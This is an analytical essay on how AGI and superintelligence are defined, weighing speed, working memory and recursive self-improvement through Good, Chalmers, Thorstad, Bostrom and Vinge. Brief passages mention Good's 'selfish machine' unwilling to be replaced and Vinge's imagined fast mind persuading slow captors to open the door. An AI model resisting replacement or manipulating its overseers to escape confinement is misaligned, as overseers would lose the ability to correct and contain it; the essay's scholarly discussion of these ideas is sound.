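# Definitions of superintelligence: speed, working memory and self-improvement as differences from artificial general intelligence

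## How AGI and superintelligence are commonly explained

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all of them. Both definitions compare a system's performance with that of people, and neither covers how the system achieves it. Explanations for the general public usually add that a superintelligence thinks faster than people, holds more in its working memory, or improves itself. Readers could easily conclude that these features distinguish ASI from AGI. Sometimes the writer means this, but more often the writer does not say whether the features are part of the distinction.

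Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, by Deni Ellis Béchard, discusses all three features but defines superintelligence by performance alone, as exceeding the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. At the end, Béchard imagines human-level judgment combined with "vast working memory and extraordinary speed" and finds rapid self-improvement plausible from there. TechTarget's *What is artificial superintelligence (ASI)?*, an explainer for people who work in IT, lists self-improvement among the defining characteristics of ASI. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of a longer essay, the physicist Anthony Aguirre sorts the terms into a table of AI types. AISafety.info, a project that writes introductions to AI safety, explains the terms in an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. It uses the philosopher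 Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bergmann and Downie (2024) explain both terms in IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, which IBM updated in July 2026. Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* dates from September 2026.

| Explanation | Speed | Memory | Self-improvement |
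|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | Something to add to AGI | Something current models already have | The way from AGI to superintelligence |
| TechTarget | A benefit of ASI | Absent | A defining characteristic, and also a danger |
| Keep the Future Human | One respect in which ASI might excel | Part of an illustration of ASI | A footnote, on AI at human level |
| AISafety.info | Absent | Absent | A way to reach ASI |
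| Bergmann and Downie | Absent | Something AGI still needs | Absent |
| Business Today | Something a narrow AI can have | Not in the definition | A historical note on an idea from 1965 |

No definition in the table makes speed or working memory a requirement for superintelligence. Aguirre's definition in *Keep the Future Human* comes closest, but it allows the lead over people to lie in "generality, quality, speed, and/or other measures", so speed is optional. Self-improvement is the only one of the three features that some writers treat as part of the meaning. TechTarget does so, and Built In's *What Is Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)?* counts autonomous self-improvement among ASI's "defining traits". Six pages are too few to be a survey, and explainers of this kind are evidence about how people use words rather than about machines.

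### Criterion, advantage and route

Three terms help to distinguish these claims. A criterion is a condition that a system must meet to count as AGI or ASI under a given definition. An advantage is a feature that helps a system perform better but is not part of the definition. A route is a process by which a superintelligence might come about. In chess, for example, the criterion for becoming a grandmaster is achieving a certain rating and certain tournament results. A good memory for openings is an advantage. Years of work with a coach are a route, but a player who meets the criterion without a coach is still a grandmaster.

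Popular accounts are inconsistent mostly about self-improvement, which they treat as part of the definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI), a way to reach it, or something it might be able to do. TechTarget lists "the capacity for self-improvement" among the defining features of ASI, but elsewhere warns that such systems could also improve and modify themselves, as if this were only a possibility. *Hyper-intelligent systems*, a page from the engineering association IEEE, calls recursive self-improvement "a defining theoretical property" of hyper-intelligence, which here is nearly a synonym for superintelligence. Another IEEE page, *hyper intelligence*, describes the same process as a way a system might surpass every human benchmark. *आर्टिफिशियल सुपरइंटेलिजेंस*, an explainer from the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, says an ASI's abilities could grow very quickly if it were able to keep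 improving itself, which implies that self-improvement is not a criterion for being an ASI.

In *What comes after AGI?*, Google DeepMind's Tim Genewein (2026) lists recursive self-improvement as one of four pathways from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The others are larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, and better coordination among AI agents. If any of these three is enough by itself, a superintelligence could arrive without ever having improved itself. Two people could then agree that a system outperforms every research institute in the world and still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence, because one treats self-improvement as a criterion and the other does not.

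Memory poses a different problem because people also want it for AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has listed better memory and longer context windows among the breakthroughs that AGI may still need, according to Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. A context window is the amount of text a language model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bergmann and Downie likewise write that most researchers think AI still needs long-term memory to reach AGI. If they are right, having a good memory does not distinguish ASI from AGI. The amount of memory might, but none of the six explanations gives an amount.

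### Where the term AGI came from

The meaning of AGI has also changed. MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind wants to define what counts as artificial general intelligence* (2023) credits the term to Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who suggested it to his fellow researcher Ben Goertzel as the title of a book published in 2007. Legg says he had no especially clear definition and did not feel he needed one. He was thinking of "a field of study, rather than an artifact", and the important word was "general", which he meant as a contrast with programs such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, that did one thing very well.

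Goertzel and the other pioneers expected machines to surpass people, since they saw no reason why human intelligence should be the limit. They used a separate term, ASI, for that later stage. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, Musser describes how the two terms have since been confused. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells him that many people who now say AGI mean what he would call ASI, or something about consciousness. Musser argues that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely construct an argument.

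This seems the right way to look at it, and it explains a good deal of the quarrelling. Someone who cares only about generality can hold that AGI arrived years ago, as Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig did in a 2023 essay. Someone who also sets a level has to say which one, and the levels are far apart:

- Bergmann and Downie would count a system with the abilities of an average, unremarkable person as AGI.
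- OpenAI's charter, which they quote, asks for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- "Full" AGI in Keep the Future Human performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and Aguirre concedes that no human has this kind of intelligence.

These definitions compare the machine with different groups of humans, called reference groups, which range from an ordinary adult to the best expert in each field. Aguirre's table classifies a machine that matches the best expert in every field as AGI rather than superintelligence, though a reader using Bostrom's definition might well call it superintelligent.

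Money and publicity have made the meaning of AGI less clear. Aguirre mentions leaked documents in which a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that would earn OpenAI $100 billion. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Musser replies that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that current systems still lack essential faculties by others. Joscha Bach, another of the pioneers, takes the second view. He expects a truly intelligent system to learn and reason better than people after reading far less. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has dismissed AGI as a "marketing term", according to Zeteo's *AGI, ASI, RSI?*.

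### Working memory, speed and self-improvement

Working memory is the small store in which a mind holds and manipulates information during a task. To multiply 47 by 36 without paper, a person has to remember 1,410 (47 times 30) while working out 282 (47 times 6), and then add the two. Adults can hold about four items at once, though a familiar chunk such as a famous date can count as a single item. Long-term memory holds lasting knowledge, such as a language or memories of childhood. Popular accounts do not always make clear which of the two they mean, and the "enormous memory" in Keep the Future Human could be either. Scientific American credits current models with far greater working memories than people have, based on their context windows, the length of text they can keep track of. Whether a model can also work with everything in that text has to be measured separately.

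Processing speed is how quickly a mind or a machine completes a given piece of mental work. At 100 times the speed, a project that takes a person a year would take less than four days, but the result would be no better. Speed can improve the result where time was the limit, because it allows more attempts, checking and study before a deadline. It does not help with a problem the thinker could never have solved, and it helps little with an experiment that has to wait for cells to grow. Writers often mention speed alongside the number of copies of a system working together. A hundred copies can share a job that divides into parts, but a long chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, goes faster only if the thinker does.

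Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a more capable version or successor, which then does the same. If the rounds come faster or yield more each time, the result is an intelligence explosion, an accelerating growth in machine intelligence. If they yield less each time, the process gradually stops. Scientific American illustrates the idea with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which played millions of games against itself and within days could defeat the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. It is not a very good example, because AlphaGo Zero learned through a training method that its human designers had written and that it never changed, so its ability to improve stayed the same.

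People use "self-improvement" for at least three things. One of them, AI that helps human researchers, certainly exists. Coding systems such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code write and revise software, and AI companies can use them on their own software. When Béchard wrote his article, humans still set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress. Scientific American quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describing this stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". He did not think it was self-improving AI yet.

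An AI that designs its successor without help would be a different case, because no human would supply the judgment. If the successor can then do the same, this is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. The word "self" is used a little loosely, since the old system stays unchanged and a new one replaces it.

A system might also alter itself while it is running, by rewriting its own code or changing the numerical weights that store what it has learned. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. TechTarget's *Artificial general intelligence* lists the ability to "self-learn" among the major characteristics of AGI, and Bergmann and Downie expect a true AGI to learn from new experiences in real time, as children do. If learning to drive counts as self-improvement, then AGI is already capable of self-improvement, and this ability cannot separate ASI from AGI. To separate them,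 self-improvement has to mean something stronger than learning, presumably a change in the system's general ability, including its ability to learn.

### Four test machines

Bergmann and Downie call AGI a prerequisite of ASI. AGI is necessary for ASI by definition, since whatever far exceeds people at nearly every task also matches them at most tasks. It is not sufficient, since a machine with the abilities of an ordinary person would be AGI but nowhere near ASI. TechTarget reports that scientists expect a human-level system to be built before a superintelligence. They may be right, but the definitions do not guarantee that order.

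We can compare four imaginary machines by asking the same questions about each one's speed, memory and self-improvement. They are not forecasts, and they isolate single features more neatly than real systems do.

- The fast machine equals the median adult at everything but runs 100 times faster.
- The large-memory machine is at human level, except that it holds 10,000 items in mind at once.
- The self-improving machine builds better successors unaided but is below human level at everything outside AI research.
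- The fixed machine outperforms the best human groups at every cognitive task, but nobody ever uses it to change itself or to build a successor.

Speed alone does not make a machine superintelligent. A machine that matched the median adult but ran 100 times faster would still give the median adult's answer to a hard physics problem, only sooner. Musser reports a similar complaint from Goertzel, who says Astra does nothing he could not do on his own and just does it faster. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre also uses a speed factor of 100 when he sketches a bare minimum for superintelligence. But he applies it to large numbers of AGIs that are each more capable than the top human expert, not to a machine with median ability.

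A decent argument for speed is that the fast machine could do ten years of study in about five weeks and then keep going. Nobody knows how far a median adult would get with several centuries to work in. Verdict, a business and technology site, raises the general question of whether more cycles, compute and data can add up to a new level of intelligence. According to a Russian report on his essay, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Genewein thinks that once AGI exists, more speed and more agents might be enough for some forms of superintelligence, without any guarantee that every necessary ability would follow. The fast machine is therefore harder to classify than it looks, and definitions disagree on whether it counts as superintelligent.

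The large-memory machine has about 2,500 times the working memory of a person. It could keep a whole contract or a very long proof in view, but would reason about it as a person does. Béchard's article in Scientific American suggests that a large memory is not sufficient for superintelligence, because he credits current models with a working memory far beyond the human one and clearly does not think they are superintelligent. A real system with 10,000 items in view may well not stay at human level for long, since it would notice connections that people miss. In that case the memory would be a powerful advantage, but the better performance would make the machine a superintelligence.

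The self-improving machine is not a superintelligence under any of the six explanations, though a distant successor might be. It is not AGI either, since it falls below human level at nearly everything. It resembles what AISafety.info calls a seed AI, an AI with enough programming ability to start a chain of improvements that could lead to superintelligence. The same article notes that a seed AI might not qualify as AGI at first but could still have sudden and dangerous effects.

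Whether self-improvement is necessary for superintelligence can be tested with the fixed machine, which outperforms humans at every cognitive task but is not allowed to change its own code. It is a superintelligence under definitions based only on performance, such as those in Scientific American and from Bergmann and Downie. Under the TechTarget and Built In definitions, the answer depends on whether the wording requires the capacity for self-improvement or actual self-improvement. TechTarget requires the capacity. AI research is itself a cognitive task, so the fixed machine would do it better than any human laboratory and in that sense has this capacity. Requiring the capacity therefore adds nothing to requiring superhuman performance at everything. Requiring actual self-improvement would exclude the fixed machine, with the odd result that the owners of a superintelligence could make it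 stop being one by forbidding it to change its own code. Superhuman performance at everything also implies some speed. Some cognitive tasks, such as air traffic control, must be done in limited time, so a machine that beats the best human groups at every task has to be fast enough for those, whether or not its definition mentions speed.

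## Good's ultraintelligent machine: self-improvement as a consequence

The argument that a machine better than people at every cognitive task would also be better at AI research comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined his machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a definition by performance, and speed, memory and self-improvement are not part of it. Good then derived self-improvement from the definition in a couple of sentences, which come to this:

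1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, so there will "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Only the first step is the definition. The second is a claim about design work that hardly anyone would dispute, and the third follows from the first two. The ability to build better machines is therefore a consequence of ultraintelligence rather than part of its definition. The fourth step does not follow from the definition alone, because it also assumes that the machine will use this ability and that the gains will not shrink from one machine to the next.

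The fourth step also doesn't quite follow from the third, because a machine that designs better machines than people do might still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers (2010) closes this gap in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's argument. If people designed the first such machine, its own design is among the human designs it can improve on. This works only if a better machine is possible.

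The word "all" in Good's definition is also needed to guarantee that the machine could design better machines. Bostrom's definition requires a lead in virtually all domains, so a machine could qualify even if AI design were one of the exceptions. Such a machine would be odd, since AI design draws on mathematics, programming and planning, and it would have to excel at those, but Bostrom's definition allows it.

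organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* collects other passages from the paper, including some on speed. Good gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination. He expected the pulses in a computer to become perhaps a million times as fast as those in the brain, and thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many operations at once. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did. This does not count against the definition, but it is a reason for some caution about the "unquestionably".

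### Having the ability and using it

Good had already described the explosion twice, and both times people had to give the machine its task. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected the explosion once people put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the stages before that. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a small percentage more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine".

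In his 1962 essay, Good noted that a selfish machine could be unwilling to replace itself with a much better one, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. His 1965 argument does not depend on literal self-improvement, because the better machines can be entirely new ones.

Chalmers uses the term "defeater" for anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Good's selfish machine is a case of disinclination, and a government ban on the research would be a case of active prevention. Neither removes the ability, but either could prevent its use, so Chalmers predicts an explosion only "absent defeaters".

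### How later writers moved self-improvement

Good's machine surpasses people first and designs its successors afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), put self-improvement earlier. His "seed AI" can start improving itself before it reaches human level. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarise Good as proposing that machines would one day be "smart enough to make themselves smarter". This condition is looser than Good's, since a machine could meet it and still be worse than people at almost everything else.

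Chalmers distinguishes three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers argues that, absent defeaters, there will be AI within centuries, AI will be followed by AI+ within decades, and AI+ will be followed by AI++ within decades of that. The step from AI to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, rather than on self-improvement. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents have no comparable way of improving the method.

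Chalmers uses Good's argument only for the last step, from AI+ to AI++. Each system creates a more intelligent one, and after enough rounds the result is superintelligence. In his reply to 26 commentaries on the article, he describes an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase "to superintelligence". Because Good had the explosion start from an ultraintelligent machine, self-improvement was a consequence in his account, whereas Chalmers makes it a route to superintelligence by nearly the same reasoning. Chalmers also sets a higher bar. Good's "far surpass" is vague, but it hardly requires a gap as large as the one between a person and a mouse.

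In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) complain that writers use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably, and they propose separate meanings. They define superintelligence as far exceeding the best human brains in virtually all domains, and ultraintelligence as an intelligence that surpasses all human intelligence and "crucially, possesses the capacity to improve its own architecture". They take the word "ultraintelligence" from Good but make self-improvement a condition, where he treated it as a consequence, and they report his definition without that condition. As with TechTarget's definition of ASI, requiring this capacity adds almost nothing to requiring superhuman performance, because it would exclude only something like the machine described above, which is superb at everything except AI design.

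Press accounts sometimes credit the mathematician John von Neumann with coining "superintelligence", but they appear to confuse the term with "singularity". The claim usually rests on a conversation with von Neumann that Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. As Chalmers relates, they discussed ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The quoted words concern technology and human affairs in general. They do not mention intelligent machines and are no evidence that von Neumann coined "superintelligence".

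### How fast would the improvements come?

Yudkowsky has described the intelligence explosion as a question about the "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment". A machine puts its intelligence into producing more intelligence, as a saver puts interest back into an account. A simple equation makes the question precise:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{a}$$

Here *I* is the level of intelligence, *t* is time in years, and the left-hand side is the rate at which the level rises. The constant *c* sets the rate at level 1. The exponent *a* determines how much a higher level speeds up further improvement. If *a* is 1, a machine at level 2 improves twice as fast as a machine at level 1. If *a* is 2, it improves four times as fast, and if *a* is 0.5, about 1.4 times as fast.

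If the level starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1 a year, the solutions are (1 + 0.05*t*)² for *a* = 0.5, *e* to the power 0.1*t* for *a* = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.1*t*) for *a* = 2.

| Exponent *a* | Level after 5 years | Level after 10 years | Time to reach level 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 612 years |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 69 years |
| 2 | 2.00 | Infinite | 9.99 years |

In all three cases, each machine can build a better one, which is all Good claims in his third step, and there is no ceiling. But with *a* = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last (about 8, 12 and 17 years). With *a* = 1, every doubling takes about 7 years. With *a* = 2, each takes half as long as the last (5, 2.5 and 1.25 years). We can't tell from Good's argument which case we are in. We might not be able to tell from early observations either, because after five years the first two curves differ by only about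 5 percent, and no existing measure of general intelligence is that exact.

Physical limits would stop the growth before year ten, as Chalmers says of a similar calculation, and the equation would no longer apply, so the infinite value should not be taken literally. A curve of this shape can also be slow by ordinary standards. With *a* = 2 and *c* = 0.001, the level becomes infinite only in year 1,000, and growth in the first few centuries would be too slow to call an explosion. The exponent determines the shape of the curve, but the date also depends on *c*.

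Chalmers's argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In one possible failure he considers, a 10 percent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The combined gain never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations follow. This is a worse outcome than any in the table, because growth has a limit even though every machine builds a better one.

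### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks that growth of the required kind is improbable. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. He regards this as an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, partly because rapid growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known model from 1960, it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

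Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry added far more people and money as research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Artificial researchers would face the same difficulty. Thorstad admits that they would handle a large stock of existing knowledge better than people do, but he thinks the underlying difficulty comes from the problems themselves, whoever works on them.

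Falling productivity does not by itself prevent an explosion. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports a reply by the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that the returns to research can diminish and still leave increasing returns overall, provided they diminish slowly enough. For example, suppose that a machine at level 2 supplies four times the research effort of a machine at level 1, because it is twice as good and its earnings pay for twice as many copies. Effort then grows as the square of the level. If progress also becomes harder in proportion to the square root of the level, *a* in the growth equation is 2 minus 0.5, or 1.5. With the same starting values as before, the level reaches 4 after ten years and becomes infinite after twenty.

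So the disagreement is about whether effort grows faster than difficulty. Figures for drugs or chips cannot settle it, because those fields relied on human researchers, who cannot be copied. But copies of a machine need chips and electricity, so Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits have some force. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Factories, mines and power stations may well be the slow tenth. Good wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become unmanageable, as companies and countries can. Chalmers replies to objections of this kind that proportional growth only has to continue long enough to reach superintelligence, and he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits of processing.

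Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The transistor example is convincing, but the survey is less so, because its result depends on the scale. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic: a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers, though he defends the argument, concedes that an argument that succeeds on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another,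 perhaps a logarithmic one. Without an agreed scale, *a* has no definite value.

Thorstad's strongest criticism is of the evidence that defenders of the intelligence explosion have offered. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average human. He argues that a relatively small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since there were presumably people more intelligent than Turing who could not have designed a computer.

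Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes a more structured case. It defines the rate of improvement as the effort applied to improving a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential (*a* = 1). Bostrom then lets recalcitrance fall as 1/*I*. Dividing *I* by 1/*I* gives *I*², so *a* = 2. To justify the falling recalcitrance, he supposes that computing capacity has doubled about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, as the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity shows, and that computing capacity is not the same as intelligence.

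These replies seem right, and they leave *a* = 2 without much support, but they do not show that *a* is below 1. Thorstad claims only that advocates of an explosion have yet to make their case, not that an explosion is impossible. Measurements of how much AI research is now done by AI systems would be better evidence than either Turing or transistor counts.

### The four test machines

The fast machine is not ultraintelligent, because its only advantage over a clever person is that it finishes sooner. Chalmers excludes it by assuming that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. Not everyone would agree, since Muehlhauser (2012) adopts a description of intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used, and time is arguably a resource. Chalmers describes a separate "speed explosion", in which human-level machines design faster processors and then run on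 them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the next six months, so the whole infinite series would be over in four years. The machines at the end would think extremely fast but might be no more intelligent than at the start. To begin, however, the fast machine would have to design processors, which a median adult cannot do without a great deal of study.

In 1962, Good considered something like the large-memory machine. He wrote that if his expectations turned out to be wrong, people might have to be satisfied with machines that combined "a modicum of intelligence" with an immense memory. He thought these machines would transform scientific research and trading, translate languages and write poetry at great speed, though most of the poetry would be uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The large-memory machine reasons rather better than that,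 but it does not surpass clever people at every intellectual activity, so it is not ultraintelligent either.

The self-improving machine falls far short of Good's definition because it is below human level at everything outside AI research. It does not even reach the lowest of Chalmers's three levels. It might still set off an explosion, so ultraintelligence may not be necessary for one. Chalmers allows that the process could start below human level, though he doubts that such systems will exist. He also notes that an explosion in one ability, such as programming, spreads to other abilities only to the extent that they correlate with it. The machine's successors might keep getting better at AI research but stay mediocre at diplomacy. They would count as ultraintelligent only if their other abilities caught up.

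The fixed machine meets Good's definition. It could design a better machine, but nobody asks it to, so there is no explosion. Chalmers would certainly class it as AI+, and as AI++ if it outperforms people by enough. The ban on using it for AI research is a defeater, in this case active prevention, but the machine keeps its ability, just as a concert pianist without a piano still knows how to play. It would therefore also count as ultraintelligent for El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, who require only the capacity to improve.

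A harder case would be a fixed machine whose owners also withheld the chips and electricity that a successor would need. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry here, and that a lack of resources could count either as an obstacle to using an ability or as not having it. Good's definition is easier to apply because it covers only intellectual activities, which include designing a better machine but not manufacturing it.

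## Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence: speed, collective and quality

Good's only test for his machine was that it surpass people at everything intellectual. Nick Bostrom, whose definition of superintelligence AISafety.info and many others have borrowed, began with a similar test and later described three forms a superintelligence could take. One is a mind that thinks much faster than people do. Speed is a criterion for that form, whereas in Good's account it was at most an advantage.

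### The definitions of 1998 and 2014

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among the fields he named were social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. The intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) has nearly the same definition and adds a human brain with extra circuitry to the possible forms.

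Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". He admits that this is still quite vague. The definition does not specify which domains count, how many the system must lead in, or by how much. "Many" is also much weaker than "virtually all domains of interest", which he uses elsewhere in the book, so a machine with several large gaps in its abilities might meet the first wording but not the second.

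The definition also no longer requires wisdom. Bostrom imagines an organisation of superbly coordinated knowledge workers who can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but who neglect some danger to their own survival and collapse after a short burst of growth. He counts the organisation as a superintelligence if its problem-solving ability is high enough. Under his 1998 definition, its lack of wisdom would have counted against it, and so would being a group rather than an intellect.

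The word "current" sets the comparison with people of the early twenty-first century. Without it, a system could stop being a superintelligence if people became cleverer. Bostrom points out that the world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, and that on this basis, humanity today might almost count as superintelligent by Pleistocene standards.

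### The three forms

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares intelligence with baking. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, by baking more cakes or by baking better ones. Bostrom's three forms are roughly these:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. "Much" means something like multiple orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten.
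- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in quality.

Bostrom's simplest example of the speed form is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to think as that brain does. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If someone dropped a teacup, the emulation would have more than an hour to think before it hit the floor. Bostrom expects such a mind to prefer digital objects and the company of other fast minds, because everything else would seem slow.

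The collective form is the most familiar, since firms, universities and countries already pool the intelligence of their members. They do best at problems that divide into parts, such as building a space shuttle, where different engineers can work on different components. Reaching superintelligence this way would take an enormous increase in collective intelligence. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in 10 billion is a genius of Newton's rank, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

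A commenter on the reading group's notes disputes the arithmetic. He writes that there may be 1,000 or 10,000 times as many trained composers today as in the eighteenth century, but there are not 1,000 Mozarts. He blames organisation, because people in a field have limited attention for new work. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries, which is also Thorstad's explanation. One asks whether science would keep its present pace if it were cut back to its size in the 1700s. It surely would not, so additional minds do help, though probably by much less than in proportion to their number.

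Quality is harder to describe because nobody has met a mind far above the human range, so Bostrom compares humans with other animals. Some whales and elephants probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, but they cannot make long-term plans or use complex language. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Bostrom also mentions people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise or hum a simple tune but are otherwise normal. Musical ability evidently needs its own circuitry as well as general intelligence. All humans may lack the circuitry for some other talents, and we would have little idea what those talents were.

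Two of the three definitions therefore include a speed requirement. A speed superintelligence has to be hundreds or thousands of times faster than a person, while a quality superintelligence only has to be as fast as one. A machine that gave brilliant answers at a hundredth of human speed would meet neither definition, although it might still meet Bostrom's general definition if the tasks had no deadline. None of the three definitions includes memory or self-improvement.

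### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, treated speed separately before the book did. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a mind that merely thinks fast "weak superhumanity". He thought such a mind could still be dangerous, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A prisoner would have almost two years to think for every minute that passed for the masters, and could probably find "helpful advice" that would persuade them to open the door.

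Vinge wrote that "strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed. He found it hard to say what it would be like, but he thought the difference was profound. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living". He allowed that the result might differ if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind.

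In 1998 Bostrom used "weak superintelligence" in the same sense, for an intellect about as capable as a human brain but much faster. A 2005 postscript applies the term to an uploaded human mind (a brain emulation) on a fast computer. Improving the mind's architecture might then produce strong superintelligence, which would be functionally superior as well as faster.

The definition at the start of that paper does not obviously cover weak superintelligence. A mind with ordinary human abilities is not "much smarter than the best human brains", however fast it works, unless speed counts as a way of being smarter. Bostrom calls it a superintelligence anyway. In his 2014 book he dealt with this by making speed a separate form of superintelligence, but he also began to use "weak" more loosely. For instance, he wrote that biological enhancement could lead to "relatively weak forms of superintelligence",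 meaning minds with only a small lead over humans. "Weak superintelligence" can therefore refer either to a fast mind with human-level abilities or to one whose abilities are slightly above human level.

### What digital minds might have over brains

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the book's list of ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software. The best known is the speed of the components. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times as fast. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than 120 metres a second, while light in a computer's optical connections travels over a million times faster. Because the brain's components are so slow, anything a person does in under a second uses not much more than a hundred sequential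 steps, and perhaps only a few dozen.

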